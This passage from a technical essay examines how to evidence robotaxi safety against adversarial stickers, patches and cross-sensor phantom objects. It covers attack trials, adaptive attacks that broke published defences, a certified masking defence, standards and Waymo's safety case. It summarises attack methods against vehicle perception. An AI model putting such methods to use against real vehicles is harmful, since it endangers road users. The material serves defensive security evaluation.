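Littlewood and colleagues explained why that assumption is doubtful. Attackers tend to try their best ideas first, which lowers their chance of success over time, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. The two effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show this. Some systems might also withstand unlimited effort, in which case $R(e)$ never falls to zero.

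The set of possible attacks isn't fixed either, since attackers may invent new ones. It is also unclear how to add up the efforts of different people. A hundred people with a roll of tape would probably all try much the same thing, and would reveal less about a car than one team that studied it for months. The simplest model leaves out this difference, since it treats a hundred attackers who spend a day each as equivalent to one who spends a hundred days.

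Once someone has found a weakness, others can often exploit it with little effort, so breaches come in clusters. Littlewood and colleagues therefore counted only the first breach through each weakness. Designing the first printed pattern that works might take months, but after that others only need to print it and put it up. Measuring effort this way shows how hard the first breach is, but not how much harm will follow.

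*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment on collecting such data, in which two of the same researchers took part. A later chapter, *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995), covers two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and rewards. The 1993 proposal itself advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those suffer enough breaches to study. A robotaxi fleet with no known attacks on its perception is therefore a poor candidate for such statistics.

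Recording the effort behind an attack makes its results easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues, for example, needed about two hours per car for their sign tests, not counting the time they spent rebuilding the attacks.

### Attack trials on whole vehicles

A trial on a complete vehicle includes the tracker, the fusion software, the map and the brakes, so it can measure the outcome that a safety claim rules out. Most published trials are too small to support a strong claim in either direction. If an attack fails on all of $n$ independent approaches, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

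$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If no failures are observed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63% after three approaches, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. The approaches also have to vary. Driving past one sign 299 times on a sunny afternoon gives a precise estimate for that sign in those conditions, but much less information about other junctions, rain or dusk.

The reported success rate of an attack also depends on how testers average their results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and reporting the result of the best one on each image, because a real attacker would use whichever worked. This method raises the success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars from 6.67% to 20%, because an attacker who could try all six patterns would have defeated one of the five sign functions.

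An attacker's resources have a similar effect. If each new pattern independently has a 2% chance of working on a particular car, someone who can test 50 patterns has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. A report that an attack failed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many patterns the team tried, how long they worked, and whether they could see the model's internals.

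Researchers who attack perception systems and companies that defend them both need to report their failures. Tencent's researchers, for example, gave no success rate for the stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. A company that published only the attacks its cars withstood would make them look safer than they are. Testers can avoid both problems by setting the number of runs and the definition of success beforehand. They also need runs without an attack, because some perception systems miss a good share of pedestrians or distant signs anyway.

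A company's own engineers could make stronger attacks than outsiders because they have access to the model. If they search hard for a successful attack and find none, an outsider with less knowledge will probably fail too. That inference depends on how hard they searched, which is another reason for the company to publish details of the search.

A trial's results also apply only to the software version that the team tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that anyone who modifies a defence after an evaluation must evaluate it again with an attacker who knows about the change. For a fleet with frequent updates, that means repeating at least the most successful attacks on each release.

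### Defences that adaptive attackers broke

An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Many defences have looked sound until someone tried one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner showed adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples. Researchers later examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found ways around all seven that relied on obfuscated gradients.

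A defence obfuscates gradients when it leaves a model's errors in place but makes it hard to calculate which changes to the input would increase the error most. It might round the pixel values, for example, or add random steps. The usual search for an attack then fails, and the model appears robust. An attacker can often get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness.

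A defence that survives a weak adaptive attack may still fail against a stronger one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that people have to tailor adaptive attacks to each defence by hand. Surviving a standard set of automated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

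Defences against patches have had a more mixed record. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven of them at detecting people, using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. It scored each by average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are false. Against hiding attacks, the average score was 31 out of 100 without a defence and about 76 with each of the best three.

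One of those three, PAD, takes around 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 mph would travel about 400 metres. When the team printed 30 patches and photographed them, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which would be a dangerous error in a car.

Zheng and colleagues then adapted their attacks to each defence. They easily bypassed SAC, which looks for the outline of a patch. LGS, which smooths areas of abrupt texture, failed against smoother patches. PAD held up, which the researchers attribute to its large, complex model, through which an attacker can't easily calculate gradients. That explanation is not very reassuring, since many earlier defences owed their apparent strength to the same difficulty. Zmask and Jedi resisted for a better reason. They look for properties that a patch needs to work, so a patch that avoids detection also becomes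 less effective. But both gave much weaker protection than PAD against ordinary patches.

### A certified defence, step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives such a proof for an attacker who knows everything about the defence and can put any content in one square anywhere in the image.

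The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and checks whether the label changes. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask must hide it completely. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on an image of 32 by 32, a grid of 36 masks, each 9 by 9, is enough.

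The software then works through the following steps:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the label stays the same throughout, it returns that minority label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

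The guarantee holds for any clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one of the first 36 masks hides it. The result is identical to the clean image with that mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The 36 labels therefore can't all agree on a wrong answer. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round, because once the first mask has hidden the patch, no second mask causes an error.

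A tester counts the images that have this guarantee by trying every pair of masks on clean images with known labels. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations per image, including single masks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence labels correctly whatever the attacker puts in the patch. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image.

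Traffic signs were harder to defend. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied the same defence to German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. In one normally trained network, each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit images.

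To fix this, they trained the classifier on images already covered by pairs of masks, with extra weight on the centre. The defence itself did not change, so the proof still applies. The table gives the results for the larger of their two networks.

| Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
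| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The rise from 4.8% to 60.0% is large, but the defence also makes the network misread more ordinary signs. The normally trained network without a defence misreads 0.8% of clean images, and the defended network misreads 6.3%, nearly eight times as many. Against the patches in this test, the defended network is 9.1 percentage points more accurate. The defence would reduce the total number of misread images only if more than a third of all signs carried a patch.

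This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the defence, because the researchers placed each patch at random and a determined attacker would choose the position. But even if such an attacker could make the undefended network misread every patched sign, about one sign in twelve would have to carry a patch before the 60% guarantee made up for the defence's lost accuracy. A car could recover some of that accuracy by checking its map or combining several images. A developer might also run the defence beside the normal classifier and treat disagreement between them as a warning, though false alarms would be frequent.

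The certified patch is also much smaller than the ones that have worked on real signs. The proof by Saxena and colleagues covers only one square patch. It doesn't cover the stickers in the outdoor tests by Zhao and colleagues, which took up a fifth to a quarter of the sign, or other successful attacks that used several stickers or a full-sized poster. Saxena and colleagues tested digital patches on 2,000 images of single signs, so their results also leave out the step of finding the sign in a street.

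Larger patches quickly weaken the guarantee. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ImageNet, a faster successor to PatchCleanser had 63.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 0.5% of the image and 53.4% against one covering 2%. Neither that successor nor another leading method could certify any image against two patches that each covered about 4.6%.

Certificates are also limited as evidence about a particular sign by the road. Zhou and colleagues proved that the earlier masking defences can never certify an image in which a patch has already changed the classifier's label, even when they recover the correct one. Their own method, which uses up to four masks, can certify such images. It correctly certified 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet images with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger one. A car could use such a certificate to decide how far to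 trust a sign, but most of the time it would not have one.

For now, certified accuracy is best treated as a guaranteed minimum for one component under a narrow kind of attack. It can't be multiplied across the pictures a car takes as it approaches a sign, because a classifier that lacks a guarantee for one picture will often lack one for the next.

### Checks between sensors

If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling the camera and a 10% chance of fooling the lidar, the chance of fooling both is 1%, provided the two are independent. A single object that fools both sensors could raise that chance to nearly 10%. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object that does this, and it still worked when real cameras and lidars recorded it. *Navigating Threats* describes an object meant to defeat radar as well. Its smooth metal deflects the radar signal, its coloured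 patch misleads the camera, and its reflective surfaces interfere with the lidar.

Attackers could also try to make the camera and lidar detect the same false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) found that a false object in the camera image could deceive fusion software when combined with a matching cluster of lidar points. Khan inserted both into the data instead of building the projector and the laser, so the result does not show that anyone could keep two beams aligned on a moving car.

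Evidence that a cross-check between sensors works under attack should come from tests that attack all the sensors together. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the results would assume that the sensors fail independently, when an attacker is trying to make them fail together.

Checks against a second source of data are harder to defeat when the attacker has no access to that source. For example, the ISD-SLAM defence by Nagata and colleagues uses inertial sensors to detect false lidar positions. A stored map provides a similar check for permanent stop signs but not for temporary ones, so a safety claim should treat the two kinds of sign separately.

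### Detection and repair across a fleet

No list of tested attacks will be complete, so a safety claim also needs evidence about how soon the operator would notice an unfamiliar attack. Past incidents provide some evidence. For example, Waymo took nine days to begin correcting its software after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup. But a collision is much harder to overlook than a missed stop sign at an empty junction.

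Unannounced drills would be better evidence. Testers could alter a sign on a closed road, or insert a false detection into recorded data, and measure how long the monitoring team took to find it. If the team found all 20 varied test cases within a day, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that the team would find at least 86% of similar cases within a day.

Drills also show how many attacks a system's owner misses, because the testers know about every attack. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that the owner doesn't see every breach, so the owner's count may be too low. They suggested using the attacks missed in drills to correct the owner's estimate of security in normal operation.

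An operator can stop its cars from using a street sooner than it can correct the software, and a safety claim should include both times. Avoiding the street limits the harm there, but the same pattern would work elsewhere until the software is corrected.

### Where a sticker falls in the standards

Engineering standards divide this subject in a way that can make it unclear which of two teams is responsible for a sticker on a public sign. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a network failing to recognise a dirty sign, and leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. It therefore covers ordinary graffiti but may not cover a pattern designed to deceive the car, even though the same weakness in the network may cause both failures.

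ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A sticker does not alter these systems, but a developer can reasonably include false sensor input among the threats to analyse. The standard's guidance is close to the 1993 idea of effort, because one of its methods rates attacks by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the target and opportunity an attacker would need.

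UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition of approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The United States is not one of them. Manufacturers must assess risks and keep monitoring for attacks after sale. The regulation's example threats mostly concern communications, servers, software and data, so a manufacturer could comply without giving much attention to printed signs.

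A safety case under UL 4600 covers the whole automated product, but the standard sets no pass mark for crashes or attacks. The case should address sticker attacks that could cause an unreasonable risk, whichever team is responsible for handling them. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses errors in a vehicle's AI components, and a misread sign is such an error. The developer still has to decide which attacks to test.

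Laws differ in the evidence they require from companies. In the United States, NHTSA's reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not to run attack trials. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and applies Regulation 155 alongside them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. That standard is hard to meet under a sticker attack, since a careful driver would usually still recognise the sign.

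### What Waymo claims from its crash data

Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says the data are not meant to determine what level of safety is reasonable. The company decides that before it releases a new configuration, using approval guidelines for each candidate version of the software. A separate safety case explains why this process is adequate. It describes the system, the test methods and measures, and the results, and is meant to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

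For some of these advance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the developing conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. But it still measures how well the car avoids a collision, and it would not reveal a pattern that stops the car from recognising the conflict.

If the approved versions then have few crashes, that is a good reason to trust the process that approved them, and Waymo argues that the low number of crashes also supports expansion to new areas. The same reasoning applies to security only to the extent that attackers have tested the cars. In its summary of the safety case, Waymo does not say which attackers it considers or how many attack trials the cars have passed, so readers cannot judge the security argument from the summary.

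### A combined claim

A fuller claim would include a crash rate in ordinary driving, a list of attacks with test results, and the time needed to detect and respond to them. The figures below are invented, except for Waymo's crash rates and mileage.

For the first part, the operator reports its serious-injury rate, which for Waymo is about 0.011 per million miles. At mid-2026 mileage, Waymo's fleet has about 40 fewer serious crashes a year than human drivers would, so attacks would have to cause about 40 more a year to cancel out that benefit.

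For the second part, suppose independent testers try each listed attack on 299 varied approaches and the car never acts dangerously. The chance of a dangerous action is then below 1% per approach. If 200 cars a day pass an altered sign and 2% of dangerous actions seriously injure someone, the sign causes at most

$$200\times0.01\times0.02=0.04\text{ serious crashes a day}.$$

If the operator finds the sign within five days, each incident adds at most 0.2 serious crashes. About 200 such incidents a year would use up the margin.

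The third part matters most for attacks not on the list. In the worst case, a new pattern makes every passing car act dangerously, and the same street would produce four serious crashes a day, or 20 in five days, half the yearly margin. If the operator closed the street to its cars within an hour, about eight cars would have passed, and the expected number of serious crashes would be 0.17. A response time adequate for a tested attack may therefore be far too slow for a new one.

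Each part of the evidence must include the conditions under which it stops being valid. A software update requires new trials, and a newly published attack should be listed as untested until testers have tried it. The response time must also hold when several places are attacked at once. If someone put up 50 copies of the pattern in one night, closing each street within an hour would still allow about eight serious crashes. The operator would need a rule for pausing the whole fleet after the first few unexplained failures, and a way to keep people from triggering it just to stop the service.
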